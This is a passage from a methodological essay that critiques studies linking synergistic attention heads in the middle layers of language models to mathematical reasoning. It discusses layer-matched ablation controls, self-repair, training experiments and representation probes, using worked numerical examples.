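Suppose a model has 30 layers of 10 heads. Each head removed from the middle ten layers costs 1 point of accuracy, and each head removed from any other layer costs 0.2 points. Synergy scores are higher in the middle layers, but within a layer they are random. Removing 50 heads then has these effects:

| Heads removed | Where they sit | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 50 most synergistic | All in the middle ten layers | 50 |
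| 50 random | About a third in the middle ten layers | About 23 |
| 50 most redundant | All in the other layers | 10 |

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found the same order in their accuracy test, as did Zhang and colleagues in Gemma 3 12B. In the example, the order comes entirely from the layers. Zhang and colleagues left the first and last layers out of their test, but doing so in the example would raise the average loss from random heads only from 23.3 to 24.3 points, because 18 of the 20 outer layers would still be in the test.

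Researchers can solve the problem with a layer-matched control, in which they draw as many random heads from each layer as they targeted there. In the example, accuracy also falls by 50 points with the control set, so the gap disappears. If a gap remained in a real model, it would show that the scores can be used to identify important heads within layers. Neither group describes such a control.

Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) used layer matching for a related purpose in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*. They trained language models to report their own internal signals, such as the activation of one neuron. They then ranked attention heads by how much worse the reports became without each head, once for natural activations and once for values they had inserted. Many heads ranked near the top both times, but that could happen just because the top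 heads in both rankings came from the same layers. In a model with 300 heads, two random lists of ten share 0.3 heads on average. If both lists are drawn from the same three layers, with 30 heads in total, they share 3.3. Tang and colleagues therefore compared the overlap with that of random heads from the same layers, and found that the real overlap was larger.

Layer matching becomes difficult when the target set is large. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes a group of 443 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia-2.8B that helps the model predict a block of random tokens when the block appears a second time. Removing the group destroyed 97.1% of this ability. Removing an equal number of the remaining heads destroyed only 2.9%, while removing a layer-matched control set destroyed 90.5%. But the group contained more than half the heads in 17 layers, so the layer-matched set had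 to include 222 of the group's heads. Neither control therefore shows whether layer position explains the effect, because the layer-matched set overlaps with the group and the remaining heads are mostly in other layers.

Damaging a quarter of the heads, as Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues did, could cause the same difficulty. In the 30-layer example, a quarter is 75 heads. If they were all in the middle ten layers, they would take up seven or eight of the ten heads in each layer, leaving too few for a separate control. Researchers can damage fewer heads or compare heads within each layer. For instance, they could remove the three most synergistic heads from every layer in one run and the three least synergistic in another. The two sets would have the same depth and no heads in common.

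A layer-matched test may be too strict for one version of the synergy claim. The middle layers may matter because their heads combine information, and matching by layer would then remove part of the effect the researchers want to measure. If the gap disappeared with matching, synergy could still be important, but the scores would be no better than the layer number at finding important heads.

### Damage that has little to do with reasoning

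During training, later layers only receive residual streams that contain the usual output of every head. When researchers zero a head or add noise to it, those layers receive vectors unlike any in training. They may then work badly even if the altered head played no part in solving the problem.

Suppose a head always adds a vector of length 10 in the same direction, give or take about 1 depending on the problem. Only the variation carries information about the problem. There are three common ways to replace the head's output:

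| Replacement | Typical change in length | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10 | Also removes the constant part, which later layers may rely on |
| The head's mean output over many prompts | 1 | May not fit with what other heads write for this problem |
| The head's output on another prompt (resampling) | 1.4 | Inserts information about the wrong problem |

Zeroing a head makes a change ten times as large as the information it removes. If middle-layer heads have larger constant parts than other heads, zeroing them will do more damage for that reason alone. Zhang and colleagues zeroed heads, and Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used noise in their accuracy test, so neither result shows what would happen with a replacement that changes the heads' outputs less.

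Anyone who resamples heads in an accuracy test would also need to repeat the test with many replacements. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the outputs of layers in a 7-billion-parameter model with outputs from 15 other prompts. On average, the replacements removed the layer's contribution to the model's preferred token, but the effects of single replacements varied a great deal.

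Zeroing can even push a model towards a different answer. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied models that judge whether a statement is true or false. They compared each statement with a partner that has the opposite truth value and described any change to a component as a dose,

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

where $v$ is the value that the researcher gives the component, $m$ is the midpoint of its normal values for the two statements, and $\Delta$ is its normal value for the partner minus its normal value for the statement itself. A dose of 1 leaves the component as it was, a dose of 0 removes the information about truth, and a dose of −1 gives the component the value that belongs to the opposite answer.

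If a neuron has an activation of 6 for a true statement and 4 for its false partner, the midpoint is 5 and $\Delta$ is −2. Setting the neuron to zero then gives a dose of $2 \times 5 / (-2) = -5$, which puts it on the false side of the midpoint, five times as far away as the false statement's activation. Setting the neuron to its average over equal numbers of true and false statements gives a dose near 0 on average, though the dose for a particular pair can still be large. Maths problems don't naturally come in true and false pairs, so it is harder to say what dose a zeroed head receives on them.

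General damage lowers measured accuracy in a simple way if it stops the model from finishing its answer. Zhang and colleagues stop a response when it contains a final-answer pattern or reaches the length limit, so a model that starts repeating itself or puts its answer in an unusual form can lose points without making any mistake in arithmetic. Here are invented results for 100 questions:

| Outcome | Synergistic heads removed | Layer-matched heads removed |
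|---|---|---|
| Correct number | 30 | 55 |
| Wrong number | 25 | 35 |
| No number found | 45 | 10 |

The accuracies differ by 25 points. Among the responses that contain a number, however, 55% are correct in one column and 61% in the other, so most of the gap comes from missing answers. Comparing 55% with 61% isn't quite fair, because the questions that still get an answer may be easier, so publishing all three rows is best.

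Three controls would help to separate damage to reasoning from general damage:

- Fluency: does the damaged model still predict ordinary text well?
- Answer format: can it repeat a number from the question in the required form?
- Other tasks: how much accuracy does it lose on questions that need no multi-step reasoning?

The last control needs care because errors accumulate over a long solution. Damage that affects every step equally will therefore reduce accuracy more on eight-step questions than on one-step questions, which can look like damage to reasoning in particular. A better control task would be equally long but need no reasoning, such as copying a list of eight numbers, where one slip also makes the answer wrong.

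### Repairs as well as harm

Damage can also turn wrong answers into right ones, and an accuracy figure shows only the net result. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, counted changes in both directions. They had StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models, predict single tokens in Java programs. They grouped each head's attention patterns by similar shape, then trained a classifier to judge from these groups whether the model's prediction would be correct. The classifier was right 55% to 70% of the time, depending on the task.

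Katzy and colleagues used the classifier to rank heads by how strongly their patterns pointed to a correct or an incorrect prediction. They then zeroed between 1 and 800 heads from either end of the ranking, from its neutral middle, or at random. They tested each set on 1,000 predictions that the intact model had got right and 1,000 that it had got wrong.

Removing a few heads from either end of the ranking helped. At best, the largest model gained 271 correct predictions of where a line should end, or 13.6% of the 2,000 cases. Removing too many led to collapse, in which the model lost every correct prediction and fixed no errors. When the 3-billion-parameter model, which has 720 heads, had to fill in text strings, it collapsed after losing 200 of the heads linked to correct predictions or 100 of those linked to errors. Removing random or neutral heads caused a more gradual decline.

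The gain depends on the equal mix of right and wrong predictions. Suppose the damage corrected about 300 of 1,000 wrong predictions (30%) and spoiled about 30 of 1,000 right ones (3%). If the model had started with 90% accuracy, the same rates would mean 60 predictions corrected and 54 spoiled in 2,000 cases, a gain of only 0.3 percentage points.

The collapse is relevant to the synergy experiments because the ranking didn't use synergy. Removing heads from either end of the ranking, including the end linked to errors, did more harm than removing random heads. So removing heads in a chosen order can do more damage than removing them at random, even when the property used to rank them isn't what makes them important. Katzy and colleagues don't describe matching their random heads by layer, so layer position might explain part of their result too. They also tested single tokens of code, where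 a model has no chance to reason in writing.

### Losses that the model hides

A model may also lose little accuracy without a head it normally depends on, because other parts of the model compensate. Researchers call this self-repair. It could make redundant or random heads look less important than they are.

McGrath and colleagues measured each layer's importance in two ways while their model completed facts, such as which sport a person plays. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the logit (the number that the model turns into a probability) of the model's preferred token. The total effect is how much that logit falls when the researchers replace the layer's output and let later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because later layers also lose whatever they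 took from the original output.

In McGrath and colleagues' examples, when they replaced the output of one attention layer, a later attention layer raised the preferred token's logit more than before. Some later MLPs, which normally lower that logit, lowered it less. If a layer adds 2.0 to the logit and the rest of the model makes up 1.5 when that layer is ablated, the logit falls by only 0.5, a quarter of the layer's actual contribution.

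According to Ahmad and colleagues, Rushing and Nanda's *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) identified two causes of self-repair. One is normalisation, which rescales the residual stream and so can enlarge the remaining contributions when one is removed. The other is a small number of neurons that normally counteract an earlier head and do so less when that head is removed. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and probably has no single explanation.

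Ahmad and colleagues disagree. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two neurons that carried just over half of the true-or-false verdict. They then weakened the signal in these neurons by degrees and measured how 81 later components responded. If a component were a spare that switches on after a loss, its contribution would stay flat until the signal became weak enough and then rise. Instead, 68 of the 81 changed roughly in proportion to the dose:

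$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $E$ is the component's contribution to the verdict, "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the neurons, and $\gamma$ is a fixed slope. For 52 components the slope was negative, so they counteract the neurons even in the intact model. Ahmad and colleagues call these components counterweights. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation the researchers checked.

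Suppose a head adds 5 to the logit of the right answer and a counterweight responds to the head by subtracting 2, for a net effect of 3. Removing the head also removes the counterweight's response, so the logit falls by 3 instead of 5, even though no other component has replaced the head's contribution. Counterweights could therefore explain why damaging redundant heads causes only a small loss of accuracy, even if no other head holds a copy of their information. Ahmad and colleagues tested only one answer token in one task, and they leave open whether the account holds when a model writes longer text.

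Opposition of this kind is common in intact models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous layer had added, mainly in the first two-thirds of the model. The cosine similarity between neighbouring contributions averaged about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. The correction was larger when the earlier layer's output was stronger. It was especially frequent at numbers and punctuation, so it may well be common in maths solutions.

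Further training can change how much a model compensates for the loss of an attention head. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that this self-repair increased for one head as researchers trained the model to complete sentences with the right name. A head might therefore seem less important after extra training because the model compensates better, even if it uses the head as much as before. This could make comparisons between base models and models trained to reason misleading.

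Removing a head while holding later components at their normal outputs can reveal hidden losses, because those components can't respond to the removal. Tang and colleagues suggest a remedy of this kind. It works when the intact and damaged models read the same text. In an accuracy test, however, the damaged model writes its own solution, so there are no recorded outputs from the intact model for that text.

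Earlier researchers met a related problem when editing information inside BERT, an older language model. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape et al., 2022) found that BERT's internal vectors held much the same information about sentence structure twice. In the original model, the first half of the vector gave 2.2 nats about a word's position in the sentence's structure, the second half gave 2.6, and the two together gave only 2.7. In PID terms, redundancy exceeded synergy by $2.2 + 2.6 - 2.7 = 2.1$ nats.

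Researchers trained a probe to read sentence structure from a model's vectors, then used the probe to edit that information. The vectors can hold several copies of it, and the probe can learn to read one copy while the model uses another. Editing the probe's copy then leaves the model's answers unchanged, so the researchers wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use sentence structure. Tucker and colleagues hid random parts of the vector while training the probe, which forced it to learn every copy. With these dropout probes, they found effects in models where the earlier method had found none, including one trained to answer questions. An ablation that removes only one of several copies can also miss that a model depends on the information.

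### One head or many

Testing heads one at a time can give a different order of importance from removing them cumulatively. Suppose two heads, A and B, together account for 40 points of accuracy:

| Relation between the heads | Lose A only | Lose B only | Lose both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each does the same job | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| The job needs both | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Each does a separate job | 20 | 20 | 40 |

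If two heads do the same job, removing only one of them makes it look useless. In a cumulative test, whichever of the two the researchers remove second seems to cause the whole loss. If the job needs both heads, the first removal causes the whole loss and the second seems harmless. A cumulative curve therefore can't show how much each head matters, because the loss from removing a head depends on which heads the researchers have already removed.

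*The Communication Map of a Transformer* contains examples of several of these patterns. The researchers removed the five heads in each model that most clearly support repeating earlier sequences. The models lost between 3.6% of this ability, in GPT-2-large, and 63.7%, in another model, so in some models other heads could provide nearly all of it. In four models, removing the five heads alone caused a substantial loss. When the researchers added that loss to the loss from removing the rest of the larger group they belong to, the sum was well over the loss from removing the whole group, as happens when a task needs both parts.

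The relation between two heads can change during training. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) follows two attention heads in Pythia-14M that help the model interpret ambiguous words. Early in training, removing both heads did far more damage than removing either alone. By the end, removing one particular head did nearly as much damage as removing both.

Compensation can also run out. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed, one by one, ten heads in Pythia-410M that retrieve information from earlier text. As the surviving heads contributed less, the backup response from other heads grew. Heads that normally suppress copied tokens did so less and less. By the tenth removal they had almost stopped, so easing the suppression further could do little to offset more removals. Something similar may explain why accuracy in Mishra's pruning experiments held steady at first and then dropped sharply.

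### Can a damaged model correct itself in writing?

The self-repair experiments above measure how a model predicts a single token. A model that writes a long solution can also recover by rereading a wrong step and correcting it. Suppose that damage causes errors in 20 out of 100 solutions that would otherwise have been right, and the model corrects half of them. Accuracy then falls by 10 points rather than 20.

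Damage to the checking itself would have the opposite effect. Suppose the intact model makes an error in 20 of 100 solutions and corrects 10 of those errors. If the damaged model makes the same errors but corrects none, accuracy falls by 10 points even though the model calculates as well as before. Someone who looked only at final answers might conclude that the missing heads do arithmetic.

Researchers could tell these cases apart by planting the same error in partial solutions and letting the intact and damaged models continue from there. The share of solutions each model corrects would measure its checking separately from its calculation. Both models would need a generous length limit, since a correction takes extra tokens and a damaged model may need more of them.

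### Why can other researchers remove middle layers?

Other researchers have removed some of a model's middle layers with little effect, which is surprising if those layers do most of its reasoning. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues cite several such studies. One of them, ShortGPT, found that the layers of language models are more redundant than expected. Others found that models can learn to skip middle layers entirely, or that early layers contribute more than intermediate ones.

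Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues reply that the tasks in those studies may have required little integration of information. Zhang and colleagues similarly write that GSM8K and MATH are more sensitive than many other tasks to interventions that disrupt multi-step computation. But for this they cite only the papers that introduced the two benchmarks, which did not study damaged models.

The reply is plausible, but general damage would produce the same pattern, because small errors build up over a long solution. The way each model was damaged may also explain part of the conflict. A model might still work without a layer but fail when noisy heads keep adding errors to the residual stream. Zhang and colleagues set the heads' outputs to zero, so this explanation doesn't apply to their results.

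A direct test of the reply would vary how much information the model must combine, while keeping the amount of calculation the same. For example, the model could solve ten separate sums in one condition and a chain of ten in the other, where each sum uses the previous result. The sums would be equally difficult, and the answers would have the same format and length.

Suppose the damaged model gets 95% of the separate sums right. If the damage only makes each sum less reliable, the model should complete about $0.95^{10}$, or 60%, of the ten-sum chains. If it completes only 30%, the damage has also harmed its ability to carry results forward. If the reply is right, removing synergistic heads will cause a larger extra loss than removing layer-matched heads. If the synergistic heads proved just as necessary on the simple tasks used in the pruning studies, a lack of integration in those tasks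 couldn't explain why the middle layers seemed dispensable.

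## Do other tests point to the same components?

If the most synergistic heads are central to a model's reasoning, training only those heads should improve the model more than training only other heads. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues tested this prediction and traced when the synergistic middle layers form during training. Zhang and colleagues examined what the vectors in those layers represent. These tests don't damage the model, so they avoid the problems of ablation, but they have other limits.

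### Training half of the heads

The training experiment used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics. The researchers compared three conditions, updating only the most synergistic half of its attention heads, only the most redundant half, or only a random half.

They made this comparison under two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce worked solutions, which here came from a dataset called OpenMathInstruct-2. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions, and training makes the successful ones more likely. For this, the researchers used the MATH training problems and a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares several solutions to the same problem. If solution $i$ earns a reward $r_i$, its advantage is

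$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

Training raises the probability of solutions with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer 0, and three of the model's eight attempts at a problem are right. Each right solution then has an advantage of 1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. If all eight attempts are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem.

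Each reinforcement-learning run lasted 5,000 steps, with eight sampled solutions per step and a limit of 1,024 tokens. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues ran each condition five times. The models with trained synergistic heads scored higher on MATH than the other two groups, with a Hedges' $g$ of about 1.4 over random heads and 5.0 over redundant heads. Hedges' $g$ is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread between runs, $s$, with a correction for small samples:

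$$g = \Big(1 - \frac{3}{4(n_1+n_2)-9}\Big)\,\frac{\bar x_1 - \bar x_2}{s}$$

With five runs on each side, the correction is 0.90, so a $g$ of 1.4 means the gap was about 1.5 times the spread. The gain could be small or large, depending on that spread. If runs of the same kind typically differ by 0.5 percentage points, the gap is 0.8 points, but if they differ by 2 points, it is 3.1 points. The paper gives the effect sizes in its text but shows the accuracies only in a chart.

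The advantage over redundant heads is much more certain than the advantage over random heads. With five runs per condition, a standard t-test gives a p-value below 0.0001 for redundant heads ($g = 5.0$) and about 0.04 for random heads ($g = 1.4$). The 95% confidence interval for the random-head $g$ runs from just above zero to about 2.7. The paper also doesn't specify whether the five random runs trained five different random halves or the same one each time.

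If the spread was similar in all three conditions, the runs that trained a random half of the heads finished 1.4 units below the synergistic runs and 3.6 units above the redundant ones. The synergistic and redundant halves together contain every head, so a random half has about equal numbers from each, and one might expect its runs to finish midway between the other two. The experiment therefore mainly shows that the redundant half is a poor place to train, and gives weaker evidence that the synergistic half is an unusually good one.

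Layer position could also explain this. If the model follows the usual pattern, most of its redundant heads are in the early and late layers, and training may work badly when the middle layers can't change. Researchers could check by training the more synergistic half of the heads in each layer, then the less synergistic half.

### The best checkpoint of each run

The researchers evaluated each reinforcement-learning run every 500 steps from step 2,500 to step 5,000 and reported the best of the six results. They used MATH both to choose the checkpoint and to report its accuracy, so chance inflates the reported figures somewhat. If each evaluation has independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of six will be about 1.3 points above the run's typical level on average.

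The bonus biases the comparison because it is larger where accuracy fluctuates more. If accuracy fluctuates by 2 points in one condition and 0.5 points in another, the bonuses would be 2.5 and 0.6 points, a gap of 1.9 points between equally good models. A bias like this could account for much of the advantage over random heads, but it would hardly produce a $g$ of 5. Choosing the checkpoint on separate problems would remove the bias.

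### Why supervised training showed no difference

Under supervised fine-tuning, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found no significant differences between the three conditions. They attribute this to memorisation. Citing earlier work, they argue that models tend to memorise under supervised fine-tuning and can store memorised facts in any head. Reinforcement learning favours generalisation, which they think depends on the synergistic heads. Riedl and Rosas likewise suggest that synergistic representations need reinforcement learning to unlock them, but Rosas is an author of both papers, so their agreement isn't independent.

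The researchers didn't measure how much their models memorised, and other explanations are possible. The two kinds of training used different datasets, which might have caused the contrast. Supervised training may also have taught very little to a model already specialised in mathematics, whichever heads it could change. The reinforcement-learning runs used MATH for both training and testing, so the experiment measures generalisation only to new problems of a familiar kind.

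The null result is also weak evidence against a moderate effect. If training synergistic heads had a true advantage of 1.4 standard deviations over training random heads, a test with five runs per condition would miss it about half the time. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the two kinds of training differ when synergistic heads are compared with random ones. The evidence for a difference is stronger with redundant heads, because five runs would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as the one under reinforcement learning.

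### Trainable or necessary?

Even a clear training advantage wouldn't show that the intact model depends on the synergistic heads. Suppose a head contributes with strength $w$, the ideal strength is 1, and the model's error is $(1-w)^2$. Removing the head sets $w$ to 0, and perfect training sets it to 1:

| Present strength | Error added by removal | Error removed by training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
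| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

A head that copies digits perfectly fits the top row because the model needs it but training can't improve it. An idle head fits the bottom row because ablating it has no effect and training could improve it the most. Real heads can also be both necessary and far from ideal, so a researcher has to measure the two properties separately.

Training can also give attention heads new functions. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) compares circuits (the connected components that carry out a task) in several Qwen models and a model distilled from DeepSeek. It reports that further training for complex reasoning produces new specialised heads. Some of the heads that improve a model during such training may therefore have contributed little to its reasoning beforehand.

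If removing synergistic heads substantially reduces accuracy and training them substantially improves it, their position in the middle layers may explain both effects. A head there can use what many earlier layers have computed, and many later layers can use its output, so damaging or improving it affects much of the later computation.

### When the pattern forms

In the saved versions of Pythia-1B that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues scored, the synergistic middle was absent at first, formed gradually during training and then stabilised. The transformer architecture therefore did not produce the pattern by itself, because the layers, attention heads and residual stream were already there before training.

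Architecture alone therefore can't explain the pattern. It may still determine where the pattern forms during training, because early layers have to process incoming tokens and late layers have to prepare a prediction, whatever the text is about. Training the same architecture on text with its words in random order would test this. If the middle layers still became synergistic, the pattern would have little to do with reasoning.

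The researchers expected a learned pattern to strengthen as performance improved, and they suggest that it may be a marker of competence. But they don't compare it with Pythia's performance at each stage of training. Even a close match would be hard to interpret, because so much else improves during training. Pythia-1B, a small model trained on general text, probably solves hardly any MATH problems even when fully trained, so the pattern can apparently form in a model with little mathematical ability.

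A stronger test would look for a change in synergy at the moment a model acquires a particular ability. Riedl and Rosas propose one based on grokking, in which a model first memorises its training examples and then, much later, abruptly starts to solve new ones. They predict that redundancy will dominate during memorisation and that synergy will replace it when the model starts to solve new examples. They expect this because a synergistic rule is hard to learn in small steps. In the exclusive-or example, neither coin flip alone gives any information about the answer, so adjusting the weight on one flip brings almost no improvement.

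They also predict that training penalties that suppress higher-order dependencies will delay or prevent generalisation but leave memorisation intact. They cite an earlier information-theoretic study of grokking as partial support. Confirming both predictions would link synergy to generalisation more closely than the gradual change in Pythia does.

### What the middle layers represent

Zhang and colleagues asked whether the middle layers represent abstract rules or just the words in the text. They applied three measures to Qwen3-8B-Base and then to their other four models.

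The first measure, intrinsic dimension, is the number of independent directions in which a cloud of points spreads out locally. A crumpled sheet of paper takes up three-dimensional space, but an ant on its surface can move in only two dimensions. The dimension can be estimated from the distances between neighbouring points. If 20 neighbours lie within a certain distance of a point, about 10 of them will lie within half that distance on a line, 5 on a surface and 2 or 3 in a solid. Let $R$ be the distance from a vector to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, and $r$ the distance to one of the $k-1$ nearer ones. The estimate for a layer is

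$$\hat d = \frac{1}{\text{mean of } \log(R/r)}$$

where the mean covers all the vectors and their nearer neighbours.

The researchers set $k$ to 20 and collected vectors while the model answered 50 GSM8K questions, generating at most 30 tokens for each. The estimated dimension was lower in an interior region than in the outermost layers. They interpret this as compression, in which the model discards differences between words and keeps a more compact representation. But 30 tokens cover only the start of most solutions. The researchers also didn't test text that needs no reasoning, so the lower dimension could come from how the model processes any text.

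The second measure compares representations of the same pattern in two vocabularies that share no words. For example, the pattern ABBA becomes "cat dog dog cat" in one vocabulary and "oil pig pig oil" in the other. For each of six patterns, Zhang and colleagues made 50 sequences per vocabulary. Then, at every layer, they calculated centred kernel alignment (CKA),

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\text{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(K,K)\,\text{HSIC}(L,L)}}$$

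$K$ is a table of how similar the model's vectors are for each pair of sequences in the first vocabulary, and $L$ is the matching table for the second. HSIC (the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion) measures how closely the two tables agree. CKA is 1 if the model groups the sequences the same way in both vocabularies, up to a change of scale.

Shared words can't explain why CKA rose in the interior layers, but shared length could be part of the reason. Three of the patterns have three words (ABA, ABB and AAB) and three have four (ABAB, ABBA and ABBB), so a layer that only separated short sequences from long ones would group the patterns identically in both vocabularies and get a CKA of 1.

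CKA can also be high when the sequences don't form groups. If every sequence were equally far from every other, the two tables would be identical and the usual calculation would again give 1. Randomly re-pairing the sequences of the two vocabularies would show how much of the similarity arises this way, but the researchers don't describe such a baseline.

### Reading the rule and reading the word

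The third measure controls for length. Zhang and colleagues trained a linear probe to tell which of six four-word patterns a text followed. Each text contained two complete examples of its pattern and the first three words of a third. The texts used two vocabularies, with 20 texts per pattern in each. The researchers trained the probe on one vocabulary and tested it on the other, so a probe that had learned only particular words would fail. They then did the reverse and averaged the two accuracies.

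With six patterns, random guessing is right one time in six. But the three visible words of the last example already narrow the choice to two:

| Visible words | Possible patterns |
|---|---|
| AAB | AABA or AABB |
| ABA | ABAA or ABAB |
| ABB | ABBA or ABBB |

A probe can therefore reach 50% accuracy if the layer encodes only which of the last three words are repeats. This information is abstract in the limited sense that it doesn't depend on vocabulary, but the layer can encode it without having learned anything from the two complete examples. Only accuracy above 50% shows that the layer learned from them. With 240 test texts, the margin of error around 50% is about 6 points. The researchers plot the accuracies but don't give the numbers in the text, and say only that the rule was easier to read in interior layers.

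As a control, they trained another probe to identify the last visible word, and its accuracy didn't follow the same pattern across layers. They take this as evidence that middle layers carry rules rather than words. But the word probe has to choose among many words with only 120 texts per vocabulary, so it may do badly for lack of examples. Its training and test texts also come from the same vocabulary, unlike the first probe's, so the two accuracies aren't directly comparable.

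Both probes read what a layer adds to the residual stream, not the stream itself. Information about a word from an earlier layer can remain in the stream without any later layer writing it again, so low accuracy for the word probe doesn't mean that the model has lost the word. High accuracy for the rule probe shows that the rule can be read from the layer's contribution, but not that later layers use it.

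### From layers to heads

The representation tests add evidence beyond the information scores. The scores use only the lengths of head outputs, while CKA and the probes also depend on the directions of vectors. The representation tests also use word patterns instead of maths problems, so a quirk of the GSM8K solutions couldn't have produced the same result in both.

These tests examine whole layers, but the synergy–redundancy ranking selects individual heads. In a layer with 32 heads, the information about a rule could come from one head, from several, or from the MLP. Randomly reassigning the synergy scores among the heads of each layer would change which heads the ranking picks, but it would not change any of the results on intrinsic dimension, CKA or the probes. It would not change the Pythia curves either, because they show layer averages.

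In Llama-3.1-8B, synergistic and redundant heads alternate across the intermediate layers, yet Zhang and colleagues report a band of interior layers with readable rules, similar to the one in the Qwen models. Finding such a band therefore gives no reason to prefer its synergistic heads to the redundant heads beside them.

The bands also overlap only loosely. The researchers describe them as broadly similar but don't calculate how closely the curves match. They acknowledge that the measures don't follow identical curves in every model, and their results for Gemma vary more from layer to layer. Most of a model's layers are in its interior, so two unrelated measures could easily both peak there.

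Both groups also analysed networks in which each head is a node and the pairwise scores are the links. The synergy network had higher global efficiency, which means strong links connect heads across the whole network. The redundancy network had higher modularity, which means it divides more clearly into separate clusters. These analyses use the same pairwise scores as the ranking, so they can't independently confirm it. Zhang and colleagues treat them as auxiliary evidence because the results depend on how one builds the network.

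Applying the rule probe to single heads would be a more direct test. Researchers could train a probe on each head's own output and check whether the rule is easier to read from the more synergistic heads within a layer. They could also remove those heads and check whether this makes the rule harder to read in later layers than removing other heads from the same layers does.

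## How should scores and interventions be combined?

A researcher with both a synergy score and an ablation result for the same heads has to interpret them together. The two results can agree or disagree, and each combination supports a different conclusion.

### Four possible outcomes

| | Large loss of accuracy | Small loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| High score | Supports a localisation claim, that these heads do much of the computation | Suggests a pattern the model doesn't use, or heads that have a backup |
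| Low score | Suggests necessary heads that the score misses | Gives no reason to single these heads out |

A head's score and the accuracy loss from intervening on it can be judged high or large only by comparison with other heads. The comparison heads should come from the same layers, because high-scoring heads are mostly in the middle of the model, where any damage may reduce accuracy more.

The hoped-for outcome in both main studies was a high score with a large accuracy loss. This result supports a localisation claim but doesn't establish one, because the model may need the heads to write any long answer. The claim becomes stronger if the same damage reduces accuracy less on a task that needs equally long answers but no reasoning.

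When heads score high but removing them causes only a small loss, the test may be too small, since 200 questions can easily fail to reveal a true loss of 5 points. If the loss really is small, other heads may be acting as backups, or the model may not use the pattern that the score measures. Removing the likely backups as well can separate these two explanations. For example, removing the high-scoring heads might lower accuracy by 1 point, removing the suspected backups by 1 point, and removing both by 20 points. In that case, the model needs at least one of the two groups. If removing both lowers accuracy by only 2 points, the suspected backups don't explain the small loss, and an unused pattern becomes more likely.

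The opposite case, in which a head scores low but removing it causes a large loss in accuracy, is easy to overlook. For instance, a head that copies a digit by writing vectors of constant length scores zero for both synergy and redundancy, so it falls near the middle of the synergy–redundancy ranking. Researchers who remove heads starting from either end of the ranking would reach it late, although they might reach it early in a random order. To look for such heads, they would have to test those that score low on both measures as a separate group.

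Such a test would also show how much the score misses. Suppose removing any one of 20 heads in a model causes a large accuracy loss, and six of those 20 are in the top quarter of all heads for synergy. A random quarter would contain five of them on average, so the score would be little help in finding them.

Heads with a low score and a small accuracy loss may still matter for some other task, but no evidence yet supports treating them differently from the rest.

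### How much should each result count?

Consider the hypothesis $H$ that a certain set of heads does some of a model's mathematical reasoning. Bayes' rule gives the odds in its favour after both results:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{score} \mid H)}{P(\text{score} \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(\text{loss} \mid H, \text{score})}{P(\text{loss} \mid \text{not } H, \text{score})}$$

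Each fraction is a likelihood ratio, the probability of a result if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The probabilities in the second fraction are conditional on the score. Researchers who estimate the two ratios separately and multiply them omit this condition and can count the same evidence twice.

The ratios in this example are assumed, to show the arithmetic. The researcher begins undecided, at odds of 1:1. A high score is three times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, so observing one raises the odds to 3:1, a probability of 75%.

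Next, the researcher removes the heads, and accuracy falls more than it does when random heads from across the model are removed. Without knowing the score, one would expect a loss like this 80% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 50% of the time if it is false, a ratio of 1.6. Multiplying the earlier odds of 3:1 by this ratio gives 4.8:1, or a probability of 83%.

But the score may have been high only because the heads are in the middle layers, and removing any set of middle-layer heads might cause such a loss 80% of the time. Given the score, the loss is then equally likely whether the hypothesis is true or false, so the ratio is 1 and the hypothesis's probability stays at 75%.

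A layer-matched ablation can add more evidence. Suppose the researcher counts the accuracy loss as unusual only if it is larger than every loss from ablating 19 random sets drawn from the same layers. If the hypothesis is false, this happens 5% of the time by chance. If it happens 70% of the time when the hypothesis is true, the likelihood ratio is 14.

| Evidence | Assumed ratio | Odds | Probability |
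|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1:1 | 50% |
| High score | 3 | 3:1 | 75% |
| High score and unmatched ablation, treated as independent | 3 and 1.6 | 4.8:1 | 83% |
| High score and unmatched ablation that only repeats the effect of depth | 3 and 1 | 3:1 | 75% |
| High score and layer-matched ablation | 3 and 14 | 42:1 | 98% |

The matched ablation provides most of the evidence here. It would raise the probability to 93% even without the score. If the loss were not unusual, which has a probability of 30% if the hypothesis is true and 95% if it is false, the probability would fall from 75% to about 49%.

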